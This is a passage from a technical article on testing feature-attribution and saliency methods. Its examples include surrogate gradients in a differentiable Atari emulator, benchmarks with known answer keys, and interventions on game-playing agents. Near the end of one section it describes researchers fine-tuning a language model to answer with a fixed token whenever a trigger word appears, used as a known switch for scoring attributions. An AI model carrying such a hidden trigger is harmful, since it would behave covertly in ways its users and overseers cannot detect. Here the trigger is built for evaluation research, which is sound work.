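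The signs for left and right are a more informative check, although they cover only four directions in one scene of one game. Maier and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say they "neither rank attribution methods nor study a learned agent". No follow-up since June 2026 appears to have done either.

Connecting a trained agent would make it possible to trace the agent's score back through the screen to individual bytes of game memory. Pixel saliency stops at the picture, so this would extend attribution to the game state that produced it. But for a ghost that changes colour when power runs out, the gradient would stop at the stored colour, because the timer chooses that colour through a branch. The timer's attribution score would still depend on the stand-in someone chose for that branch.

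### Sharpness and exactness

Maier and colleagues also varied the sharpness α of a sigmoid that blended a left and a right position for one sprite in a test scene. They measured how strongly the screen responded to the control value z at z = 0.25. Relative to the strongest response, the peaks were 0.53 at α = 2, 1.00 at α = 6 and 0.15 at α = 20. The response was weaker at α = 2 because a shallow sigmoid has little slope anywhere, and at α = 20 because a very sharp one has already levelled off at z = 0.25.

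But the processor's flags are bits, so z is always 1 or −1 at a branch. At those values, the same formula gives slopes of 0.21, 0.015 and 0.00000004. The gradient at α = 2 is now 14 times as large as at α = 6. A sharpness that looks best at one value of z can therefore be a poor choice at the values the program uses. A larger gradient is also not necessarily more accurate.

The straight-through correction combines an exact forward pass with a substituted derivative. Removing it leaves a fully relaxed "soft" machine, in which a read also blends the requested byte with its neighbours, using a temperature T, and the machine rounds each result to a whole number. The gradient then belongs to the computation that actually ran, except at the rounding step, which still needs a stand-in. However, the soft machine may behave differently from the exact one.

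| Sharpness α | Temperature T | First wrong instruction in a run of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 879 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 1,216 |
| 6 | 0.14 | none |
| 6 | 0.15 | 803 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 2 |

These limits follow from the rounding. A soft branch misses its target by the offset divided by 1 + e^α, and rounding corrects this error only if it is less than one half. The processor's largest offset is 127, so α must be at least about 5.5. By a similar calculation, T must be no more than about 0.144 for bytes between 0 and 255. Maier and colleagues recommend α = 6 and T = 0.14, the softest of their settings that stays exact, and confirmed its exactness over 6,000 instructions on Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

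Slightly softer settings can cause errors that are easy to miss. With α = 5.5 and T = 0.145, Space Invaders was still recognisable but lost a column of invaders. In another run, with α = 20 and T = 0.1444, the game was exact for about 40 seconds before one memory read rounded to the wrong value, so a short comparison of the two screens would have missed the error.

The recommended setting keeps the game intact, which is a separate problem from finding a flag's effect. Sharper stand-ins reproduce the game more exactly, but they have small gradients at real flag values. In the recorded run of Space Invaders, 37% of instructions were branches, so a gradient computed through even one frame of the program includes many of these small factors.

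### Choosing a stand-in and checking it

The choice of stand-in should depend on the change that the explanation is supposed to predict. For a cannon that moves one column at a time, a straight line between neighbouring positions is right. For the maze agent running out of 60 frames of power, one could use a ramp that rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 60. This gives the timer a gradient of 0.02, which adds up to the full jump of 1.2 over 60 frames. But the ramp also predicts a loss of 0.6 when the timer drops to 30, where the real score doesn't change. It also requires knowing the margin, and anyone who knows the margin can set the timer to zero and run the agent.

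When the program exposes its gates, it is often better to report the two factors of a surrogate gradient separately. The derivative with respect to the gate is 1.2, which in this agent equals the effect of flipping the gate. The other factor, 0.00226, comes entirely from the stand-in. Reporting the margin of 60 frames instead shows how far the timer is from the gate and doesn't require choosing a curve.

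If the analysis does need a stand-in, repeating it with different ones shows which conclusions depend on the choice. Useful variations include slopes ten times larger and smaller, a curve with heavier tails, and the same condition written in different units. Two settings are not enough, because they can agree by coincidence. For the timer at t = 60, k = 0.01 and k = 0.05 both give a gradient of 0.0027, but k = 0.5 gives practically none. If a ranking or sign changes between reasonable stand-ins, the explanation should not present it as a fact about the agent.

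Stand-ins can agree and still be misleading. When two power-ups are on and either is enough to make the agent chase, the derivative with respect to each gate is 0, as before, so every straight-through stand-in gives both power-ups' timers a score of 0.

The decisive check on an attribution is to change the variable and run the program again. Attacks on classifiers already do this by moving an input along its gradient and recording whether the output changes. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) ran one on spiking image classifiers with several surrogates and reported a separate success rate for each. But an attack mainly tests the inputs with large scores, so it can miss a variable that ranks low because its gradient is missing. In *FlyHack*, even attributions matched to the intervention missed important connections. Integrated gradients left 127 connections that belonged in a true top 20 outside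 its own top 40, and edge attribution patching left out 72.

The differentiable Atari is fast enough to test every possible change to a single byte of memory. It has 128 bytes, each with 255 alternative values, so there are 32,640 such changes. On an ordinary graphics card, the JAX version runs about 2.9 million instructions per second across 4,096 parallel games, so following every change for 3,000 instructions would take a little over half a minute. Many of the altered states would be impossible in play, and single changes would miss the pair of power-ups. But the results would be actual effects on the game, which one could compare directly with the surrogate gradient for each byte.

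## Scoring attributions against a known mechanism

Setting the maze agent's timer to zero and rerunning the agent checks one attribution in one state. Judging a method takes many such checks on models whose logic the tester already knows, so the tester can mark each score right or wrong.

### Building the test

The tester first picks a mechanism, such as "chase if either power-up is on", and obtains a network that implements it. The tester can set the weights by hand, which fixes what every unit computes, or train a network until its answers are correct. The tester then writes an answer key with the right score for every input in every state, runs the attribution methods, and measures how far their scores are from the key.

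A network trained on labels from a known rule may not have learned that rule. *IG2* (2024) trains a network on labels computed by adding step functions of three continuous variables and applying a threshold to the sum. Two further variables have no effect on the labels. If an attribution gives credit to one of these two, either the method is wrong or the network has learned to use that variable. Setting the weights by hand removes this ambiguity, but the network may then not resemble any that training would produce.

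The answer key can also favour some methods. For two of its three datasets, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) computes the key by moving each input of the true scoring function by 0.0001, measuring the slope and multiplying it by the input, which is a numerical version of gradient times input. If the key were computed this way for the maze agent with 60 frames of power left, it would give the timer a score of 0, so a method that missed the gate would get full marks.

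### Rival answers for a two-input gate

Even for a gate with two inputs, there are several defensible ways to define the correct attribution. One is to score an input by how much the output changes when that input alone flips. Another is to use the degree of responsibility, a measure from the philosophical theory of causation. An input's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other inputs one must flip, without changing the output, before flipping this input does change it. If no set of other inputs meets this condition, the responsibility is 0. A third is to use the Shapley value, which is the change in output when the input is switched from its baseline value, averaged over all orders of switching the inputs.

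The table gives the scores for the first and second inputs. True is coded as 1 and false as 0, and the Shapley baseline has both inputs false.

| Gate and inputs | Effect of one flip | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both true | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| OR, only first true | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| OR, both false | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| AND, both true | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |
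| AND, only first true | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| AND, both false | 0, 0 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

All three keys agree only when exactly one input to the OR is true. When both are true, as with the maze agent's two power-ups, flipping only one doesn't change the output, yet each input has a responsibility of one half. The single-flip key is right for working out what happens when one power-up expires, while responsibility is suited to identifying which power-ups are keeping the agent in chase mode.

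When only the first input to the AND is true, the output is false solely because the second input is false. Its Shapley value is zero, however, because the second input equals its baseline. If the baseline had both inputs true, the second input would receive credit for the whole change in output.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025), a software package of small tests for attribution methods, avoids that problem by choosing the baseline to suit the state. The baseline sets every input to false when an AND or OR gate outputs true, and to true when the gate outputs false. The key divides the change in output equally among the inputs that differ from this baseline. Once its scores are scaled to add up to 1, the key agrees with responsibility in all six rows above.

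The package gives no answer key for Boolean formulae in general, because Lee and colleagues found it difficult to define a baseline for them. Exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, illustrates the difficulty. When only the first input is true, all-false and all-true baselines both reverse the output, but the all-false baseline gives all the credit to the first input and the all-true baseline gives it all to the second. When both inputs are true, neither baseline reverses the output. For general formulae, the package instead uses infidelity, which doesn't require an answer key.

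### Random formulae and responsibility

In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) used responsibility as the answer key for formulae of any form. They generated ten random formulae for each number of variables from 3 to 10. The monotonic formulae contained only AND and OR, so making an input true could never make the output false. The non-monotonic ones could also contain NOT and XOR. For each formula, they trained a ReLU network with 12 inputs, at least two of them irrelevant, until it was correct on all 4,096 possible inputs, and then explained its output for each one.

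If each variable appears only once in a formula, two passes are enough to compute responsibility. In "false AND (false AND false)", the first pass works outwards from the inputs and counts the fewest flips that would change each gate's output, which is two for the inner AND and three for the whole formula. The second pass works back towards the inputs and counts how many others must flip before each input can change the formula's output. That number is two for every input, so each has a responsibility of one third. When variables repeat, the program searches the whole truth table.

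The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between the scores and the key. It treats both as distributions P and Q that add up to 1, takes their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, and computes

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.69. If the key is (½, ½) and a method assigns all the attribution to the first input, the divergence is 0.22.

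| Method | Monotonic formulae | Non-monotonic formulae |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009–0.059 | 0.018–0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.047–0.075 | 0.059–0.106 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046–0.072 | 0.062–0.109 |
| Plain gradient | 0.131–0.159 | 0.106–0.128 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.094–0.190 | 0.139–0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127–0.213 | 0.160–0.303 |
| Gradient times input | 0.339–0.499 | 0.279–0.400 |

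Each range covers the averages for formulae of 3 to 10 variables. DeepLIFT propagates differences from a baseline through the network, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues designed B-ReX, which estimates responsibility by masking groups of inputs. This gave B-ReX an advantage, because responsibility is exactly what the key contains. Shapley methods estimate a different quantity, so they would lose marks even if they computed it perfectly.

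Integrated gradients came closer to the key than the plain gradient on both kinds of formula, though the gap narrowed as non-monotonic formulae grew, with scores of 0.105 and 0.122 at ten variables. The plain gradient did slightly better on non-monotonic formulae than on monotonic ones, perhaps because every input to a pure XOR has full responsibility, which makes the key flatter and easier for a diffuse map to match.

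The poor result for gradient times input may have little to do with derivatives. If the inputs were coded as +1 and −1, multiplying by the input could change only the sign of the gradient. The gap between the two methods would then come entirely from how the study handled negative scores, since the software it used drops the signs of plain gradients by default. If false was coded as 0, every false input received a score of 0, even when it was the only reason the output was false. The paper doesn't specify the coding or how signs were handled.

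A divergence of 0.1 is also hard to interpret because the study reports no score for an uninformative map. If the formula is a ten-way AND and all ten variables are true, a map that spreads credit evenly over all 12 inputs scores about 0.06 with natural logarithms, or 0.09 with base 2. If only one of the ten is false, that variable alone is responsible, and the same map scores 0.55 with natural logarithms.

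The ranking of methods depends on how relevance is defined and on the metric. An earlier benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues called an input relevant if changing it would change the output of the gate it feeds, and counted how often a method's top-scoring inputs were exactly the relevant ones. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues objected that this definition leaves out both inputs of an OR when both are true, but they repeated the test. On the formula (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄), the plain gradient found exactly the relevant inputs 77% of the time, against 73% for DeepLIFT and 64% for B-ReX, both of which had beaten it on responsibility. The two tests also used different formulae, so the change of definition may not explain the reversal.

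### What the answer key rewards

Two of Lee and colleagues' tests contain a switch much like the power timer, but their keys treat it in opposite ways. In the interaction test, the switch is a binary variable that selects which of two weights applies to a continuous variable. The key sets the continuous variable to zero first and then the switch. By that point, changing the switch has no effect on the output, so its correct score is always 0.

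The maze agent with a single power bit p has the same form, since its score is (2p − 1) times the ghost's closeness. At a closeness of 0.6 with power on, this key would assign 0.6 to closeness and 0 to power, although turning the power off lowers the score by 1.2. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both had zero error on the hand-built interaction network. Shapley value sampling had a mean squared error of 0.073, apparently because it averages over both orders of adding the inputs and so attributes part of the output to the switch.

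In the conflict test, a binary variable (the switch) cancels a continuous one. The key removes the switch first, so the switch gets a score equal and opposite to that of the continuous variable. On the hand-built network, gradient times input and integrated gradients both had an error of 0.175, against 0.055 for Shapley value sampling. Lee and colleagues explain that the cancellation pushes the hidden units' gradients to zero, so the gradient methods give both variables a score of 0. Gradients would appear to handle switches perfectly if only the interaction test were used.

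An older benchmark, *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), takes its answer key from the data rather than from the network. Its generated images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain a T-shaped and an L-shaped block, each either lighter or darker than the background. In the XOR version, the class depends on whether the two shapes are both lighter or both darker, so neither shape alone predicts the class. The networks classified at least 99.9% of test images correctly. The key marks the pixels of both shapes as important and all others as unimportant.

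When the background was smoothed noise, an edge detector that did not use the network outperformed nearly all of the attribution methods on the XOR task, as scored by earth mover's distance. This metric measures how far the scores would have to move across the image to match the key. Most methods beat the edge detector and the other simple baselines in most settings when scored by precision, which is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lie on the shapes.

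Pixels outside the shapes can legitimately influence the network. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other in a smoothed background, so a network can use the surroundings to estimate the background behind a shape and subtract it. Statisticians call such inputs suppressor variables. They carry no information about the class on their own, and Clark and colleagues count any credit to them as a mistake. Yet changing those pixels could well change the network's output. The benchmark therefore measures how well an attribution identifies pixels that relate to the class, and an attribution can score poorly even if it correctly predicts the effect of an intervention.

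### Following a false score through a molecule

An answer key shows only that a method erred, but a network with readable weights can also show where. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand so that each detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms. In these networks, every atom has a list of numbers and repeatedly receives messages from the atoms bonded to it. Each message is the product of three terms, for the sender, the receiver and the bond. Each atom sums its messages, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. With a bias of −3, for example, a unit is active only when at least four messages of size 1 arrive.

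Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on molecules with its motif and on more than 5 million without it, and found no errors. The key marks every atom that belongs to an occurrence of the motif. The main metric, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom scores higher than a randomly chosen other atom, with ties counting as half, so a map of zeros gets 0.5.

Every network had two alternative final steps, or readouts. One takes the maximum over atoms and can produce any positive value. The other is bounded, giving exactly 1 if the motif is present and 0 otherwise. The networks classified perfectly with either readout, but the two affected gradients very differently.

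| Method | Mean AUROC, maximum readout | Mean AUROC, bounded readout |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |

With the bounded readout, the plain gradient scored 0.5 on all 14 networks. This readout contains the term ReLU(1 − p), where p reaches 1 at an atom that completes the motif. The term is then 0 and the output has levelled off, so no gradient reaches the atoms. The maximum readout keeps the gradient but sends it to only one copy of the motif when a molecule contains several.

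Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. It did worst on the fourth motif, where it ranked the atoms perfectly in 964 of 1,137 molecules. In one failure, a carbon outside the motif scored higher than two atoms inside it. This carbon is attached to a charged nitrogen with four carbon neighbours.

The cause is a unit that detects a nitrogen with at least four carbon neighbours. The baseline here has every feature at zero, so at a fraction α of the path each feature has α times its full value. Each message multiplies three features, so it has size α³, and the unit computes

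ReLU(4α³ − 3)

The unit is off until α reaches about 0.91. Above that, a small increase in the stray carbon makes the unit more active, with a slope of α². This increase passes through three more units and reaches the output once α is large enough to activate them too. The carbon's gradient jumps at about α = 0.96 and peaks near 0.98, and integrated gradients adds this spike to the carbon's score.

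The model detects the motif whether the carbon is fully present or absent. One circuit detects it when the nitrogen has four carbon neighbours, and another does when removing the carbon leaves three. But Matuszek and colleagues found that the output falls to 0 when the carbon is only partly present. Half a carbon disables the three-carbon circuit without activating the four-carbon one. The attribution therefore depends on fractional atoms, which no molecule contains.

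For the fifth motif, a stray carbon in a ring outscored a group of atoms in the motif, even though varying that carbon alone never changed the output. Its gradient was positive only when all the other features were also slightly below full strength, near the point where the network starts to detect the motif. Matuszek and colleagues followed the effect through seven successive changes to the output.

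They then built a network to make the error common. Their original network for the twelfth motif has one layer, and integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 test molecules. The new version has six layers. Four of them only copy earlier results, and they do so only if the atom has a neighbour. Every bonded atom meets that condition, so the rule for detecting the motif is unchanged for real molecules. Along the path from zero, however, the neighbours' features also influence the copies. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules, although the mean AUROC was still 0.97.

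### Nobody tested smoothing on these tasks

None of these four benchmarks on discrete or motif-based logic includes SmoothGrad. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues, Matuszek and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues (in their tabular tests) each compared seven methods, and Clark and colleagues compared sixteen. The most similar method tested is Gradient SHAP, which Clark and colleagues included. It averages gradients over sampled baselines, while SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the input.

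Smoothing has been tested in settings where the correct location is known. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) arranges several images in a grid and measures how much attribution falls on the correct one. In most of its comparisons, SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies did worse than the paper's own smoothing method, which needs less computation. These results are little evidence of how well smoothing handles switches.

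A worked example in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) is closer to the question. Its function depends on two inputs, a and b, but at any given point only one of them affects the output. At a = 20 and b = 11.9 the gradient is (1, 0), so b appears irrelevant. At b = 12.1 the gradient is (0, 1). Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18, an average slope of one half. SmoothGrad would correctly give b a score of about one half if its noise were wide enough to cover several switches. This works because the function switches between slopes without ever jumping, whereas the maze timer's effect consists entirely of a jump.

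SmoothGrad's performance on the Boolean formulae would depend as much on the network as on the formula. Suppose a network computes OR as the smaller of 1 and p + q. When both inputs are true, both derivatives are 0. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves about 8% of the copies into the region where p + q is below 1 and both derivatives are 1, so SmoothGrad gives each input a score of about 0.08. After scaling, the scores become (½, ½) and match responsibility, even though each raw score is far below one half. A network that computes the smaller of 1 and 2p + q gives the same outputs for all true and false inputs, but SmoothGrad would give p twice the score of q.

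### Do hand-built networks stand in for trained ones?

Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on hand-built networks and on trained ones with three hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Test | Gradient times input, hand-built | Gradient times input, trained | Integrated gradients, hand-built | Integrated gradients, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 3.287 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
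| AND | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Conflict | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Interaction | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.000 | 0.084 |

Scores on the hand-built networks were poor predictors of scores on the trained ones, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. On OR, gradient times input did about fifty times worse on the hand-built network than on the trained one. Its error of 3.287 is almost exactly what a derivative of 2 for every input in every state would produce, which would be a peculiarity of that construction. On the interaction test, gradient times input was perfect on the hand-built network but wrong on the trained one. For the conflict test, Lee and colleagues suggest that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish completely.

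With ten random inputs, an AND is true only once in 1,024 cases, so a network that always answered false would have a mean squared error of about 0.004. The trained AND networks averaged 0.001 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.003, but this low average doesn't show that every network learned the gate. An attribution map of all zeros would score about 0.09 on AND or OR, which makes the trained networks' scores of 0.03 to 0.07 less impressive.

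Architecture affects attribution scores even when every weight is set by hand. Matuszek and colleagues built one more network from a standard type of layer, to detect molecules with both a fluorine bonded to another atom and a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. Integrated gradients had a mean AUROC of 0.71 and never ranked the atoms perfectly. The network represents both oxygen and a missing atom as a list of zeros, so the oxygen's input doesn't change along the path from the baseline and its score is 0. Matuszek and colleagues say that their networks show that a failure can happen and why, but not how often it happens in trained networks. They warn against treating the scores as a ranking.

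A failure on a hand-built network is good evidence against a claim that a method always works, since one counterexample is enough. A perfect score is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the method can still fail on another implementation of the same rule. The trained Boolean networks fall between hand-built networks and game-playing agents. They were trained on every combination of 12 bits, whereas an agent encounters a small fraction of its possible states and may have learned a rule that nobody wrote down. A real game program, such as the one in the differentiable Atari 2600, would be a larger known mechanism, but it is not a trained network either.

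Another realistic test is to train a known switch into an ordinary model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with about a billion parameters to reply with one fixed token whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They then measured how much of each method's attribution fell on that word. In the version trained to respond most reliably, deleting each token in turn and rerunning the model scored 1.000, Shapley value sampling 0.669 and integrated gradients 0.040. Lee and colleagues think integrated gradients may have scored low because it follows a straight path between inputs, and no text lies between one token and another. In a version that kept more of the original model's abilities, the scores fell to 0.078, 0.057 and −0.006, although the model still responded to the trigger every time. Even deletion put little of its attribution on the trigger, so a known switch inside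 a larger model does not guarantee a clear correct answer to score attributions against.

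## Testing explanations of trained game-playing agents

An agent that learned a game by trial and error follows a rule that nobody wrote down, so a tester cannot check its saliency map against that rule. The tester can instead change something in the game, run the agent again and see whether it responds as the map implies. Few researchers have done this for game-playing agents, and some of the best-known experiments test people's interpretations of a map more than the map itself.

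### Turning a map into a claim

Experiments can refute the claims people base on a heat map, but not the map itself. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating, for each claim, which concept is salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results. Their survey found 46 claims in 90 papers. All 46 took salient regions as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Twenty-one of the claims were based on gradient maps, and none of those came with a further test.

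Some of the claims are hard to test. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent that shot at a diver was said to have "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

A claim by Yang and colleagues closely resembles the power timer case. They reported that an agent playing Ms. Pacman locked on to the vulnerable ghosts while chasing them. In the recommended form, the claim is that the ghosts are salient, so the agent has learned to tell vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones and therefore chases the vulnerable ones. A test also needs to specify which variable changes, by how much, what stays fixed and which output should respond. For the maze agent, the claim could be that changing the timer from 60 to 0, with the ghost still at distance 4, makes the approach score negative. The gradient predicts no change, so a single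 run can decide between the two predictions.

Two of the three claims with further evidence came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents had memorised routines. They placed an extra pellet beside a path that the Ms. Pacman agent had followed in training, and the agent passed it by. They also inverted the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Both experiments used the most direct kind of test, which is to change the scene and record what the agent does.

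### Choosing a change that the game permits

The tester should edit the game state and let the program redraw the screen, because erasing or blurring pixels only distorts the picture. But editing the state can also unintentionally alter other relevant things, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, teleporting the player also changes its distance to every enemy. They contrast this with changes that preserve the concept in question, such as reflecting a symmetrical board.

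Changing a timer directly can produce a state that never occurs in play. Suppose the program also stores a flag for whether ghosts are vulnerable, and clears it only when the timer counts down from 1 to 0. Setting the timer to 0 would leave the ghosts blue with no power left. Setting it to 1 and running the game for one frame gives a consistent state, but the player and the ghosts may move during that frame. A fair comparison therefore uses a copy of the game that runs for the same frame, with the same action and random numbers, but keeps its power.

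The agent's input usually includes earlier frames. Many Atari agents receive a stack of the last four frames so that they can detect movement. If the ghost is blue in the first three frames and its normal colour in the fourth, the power has just run out, whereas if it has its normal colour in all four, the power ran out earlier. An agent that has learned to react to the change of colour might respond only to the first stack. The tester can build a consistent stack by going back several frames, editing the state there and replaying the same actions.

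Agents with memory are harder to test because a recurrent network passes a summary of earlier frames from one step to the next, and editing the screen does not change this summary. The agent might keep chasing because its memory still records that it ate a power-up. For this reason, Atrey and colleagues expect repeated interventions to work poorly on such agents. One remedy is to run the agent twice with the edited screen, once with its own memory and once with a memory recorded in an episode without the power-up. If the action changes only with the second memory, it depended on the agent's memory, which a saliency map of the current frames would not show.

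### Scores, actions and return

The tester can measure the action scores, the chosen action or the return, which is the total reward that follows. Action scores are the most sensitive and come closest to what a gradient predicts. In the maze, turning the power off lowers the approach score by 2(10 − d)/10, which averages 1.0 over the whole-number distances d from 0 to 10. The gradient predicts a change of 0 at every distance. If the agent approaches whenever its score is positive, turning the power off reverses its choice at every distance except 10.

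Return is harder to interpret because a state variable can affect the game as well as the agent. Ghosts kill the player when it has no power, so an agent that always chases them would lose a lot of return when the timer goes to zero, even though it never uses the timer. The agent that switches to fleeing would lose less. A tester who compared only returns would wrongly conclude that the first agent is the one that depends on the timer.

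To separate the two effects, the tester can show the agent a screen on which power looks inactive while it remains active in the game. The agent that ignores the timer then plays as before, but the switching agent flees from ghosts it could have eaten. The tester also has to be careful with variables that the program uses to compute reward. If reward is the change in the game's score, resetting the score corrupts the measurement, so the tester has to count the points separately.

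The tester should measure effects in many states, because the effect of the timer depends on the ghost's distance. Effects with opposite signs can cancel in an average, so the tester should also report how the effects vary. States from the same episode resemble each other, so 1,000 consecutive frames contain much less information than 1,000 frames from separate episodes.

### Joint changes and controls

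Changing one variable at a time can miss variables that substitute for each other, like the two power-ups that can each make the maze agent chase. Four runs, one for each combination of on and off, would show their joint effect. Testing every pair is feasible when the list of variables is short, since 20 variables make only 190 pairs.

Sometimes objects have to be moved together to keep the relationship between them fixed. Moving a wall of bricks sideways in Breakout also changes where the gaps are relative to the ball and paddle. Moving all three together keeps their relative positions the same, so the two experiments test different things.

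The tester then has to compare the measured effects with the attribution. A signed gradient predicts the size of each effect, so the tester can compute its error directly. Most heat maps have no meaningful units, so the tester can check only their ranking. Both tests need a control, because an agent may respond to any unusual picture. A good control makes a change of similar size to something the map marks as unimportant. Randomly generated maps provide another control, since a useful map should predict effects better than they do.

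Low-scoring variables are also worth testing because a test of only the highest-scoring variable in the maze would confirm that distance matters but miss the timer. If one of 20 low-scoring variables operates a gate, testing five at random has only a 25% chance of including it.

### Changing Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues ran their own interventions in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the tester set the game state. They trained one agent on each of two games for 40 million steps and compared three kinds of map: gradient maps, perturbation maps (made by blurring one small region at a time) and object maps (made by hiding whole objects).

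In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong players often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces behind it. Several researchers had seen high saliency around the tunnel and inferred that their agents aimed for it. If an agent has learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel should be about as salient wherever it is. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel was less salient on the left and more salient on the right, where the paddle was. They then moved the ball and paddle to the far left as well, and the saliency still did not follow the tunnel. They concluded that saliency depended heavily on location.

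This is good evidence against reading the original map as a sign that the agent recognises tunnels in general. However, the experiment compares only saliency maps. It doesn't record whether the agent steered the ball towards the moved tunnel, which it could do even if its saliency map looked different for each tunnel position.

The second experiment measured behaviour in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's own figure. The display has no role in the rules, but Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could use the score to track its progress along a familiar route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed each game for up to 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes altered the total reward, typically because the agent died early, but the display's saliency over time stayed close to that in the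 unaltered game.

The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

| Change to the score | Object map | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed throughout | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

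Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency underdetermines behaviour, and the correlations they report are weak, with the largest accounting for only about 8% of the variation. In the text they describe all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but in their table all but one have p-values below 0.001. Those p-values match what 1,000 independent observations would give, but consecutive steps of a game are not independent, so neither version deserves much weight. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero after the agent died, which could create some correlation by itself.

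More importantly, a weak correlation of this kind doesn't show that a gradient is unfaithful, because a gradient predicts changes in the output, not changes in the gradient itself. If an agent's output were a linear function of the score, the gradient would be constant and still predict every change in output exactly. The experiment does refute the idea that a steady saliency level means steady behaviour.

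The maps also correctly suggested that the agent used the score display, which was surprising because it didn't need it. Changing the displayed score harmed the agent's play, but the experiment doesn't show whether the agent used the score to guide its route or was merely confused when the score didn't match the rest of the screen.

The third experiment tested the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached the player. In the object maps, distance and saliency showed no consistent relationship for the five enemies across 1,000 frames of ordinary play. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer and farther away, the correlations were only −0.063 to 0.039. In the perturbation maps, nearer enemies were somewhat more salient during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 for all five enemies. When the researchers set the distances themselves, the correlations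 ranged from −0.126 to 0.132. Perhaps saliency in ordinary play was related to something that usually accompanies a nearby enemy, such as the player's position on the board.

For gradient maps, the slope and the correlation under intervention were exactly 0 for every enemy, which is rare in real measurements. Either the recorded saliency never varied, perhaps because it was zero throughout, or the calculation had an error. As in Breakout, the results concern saliency and not the agent's moves, so they don't show whether the agent avoided nearby enemies.

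### Explaining an action or a value

Many agents estimate how much reward they expect as well as choosing an action, and the two outputs can depend on different variables. The deep Q-network (DQN), an early and widely copied design, combines them in one number. Its output for each action, the Q-value, estimates the future reward from taking that action in the present state. One can split it into two parts:

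Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

V is the value of the state s, and A is the advantage of action a, or how far its Q-value is above or below V. Anything that affects only V raises or lowers all the Q-values equally, so it cannot change which action the agent chooses.

Suppose the maze agent has two actions, with advantages of f for approaching and −f for retreating, and a state value V of 0.01t, because more time on the timer means more ghosts to eat. At d = 4 and t = 60, the Q-values are 1.2 and 0, so the agent approaches. The gradient of the larger Q-value with respect to the timer is 0.01, but this comes entirely from V, so it isn't evidence that the timer influences the decision. An agent that always chases, with the same value estimate, would have the same gradient. Differentiating the gap between the two Q-values removes V and gives 0 for the timer, as before.

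*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) uses DQN agents to compare five methods that hide or blur parts of the screen. Four of the methods regularly highlighted the in-game score, but none of the examined maps from the fifth, SARFA, did. SARFA measures effects specific to the chosen action. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but it need not favour any particular move.

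The method that Greydanus and colleagues proposed for game agents in 2018 also mixes the two. It blurs a small circle of the screen and takes half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores. If blurring raises each of four scores by 1, the region gets a saliency of 2, although the agent's preferences among the actions are unchanged. They also made separate maps for the value estimate, which is the better approach when the agent has a separate output for it. Eight of the claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey, including the tunnel claim about Breakout, came from this work, and none of the eight was tested further.

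### Judging gradient maps by eye

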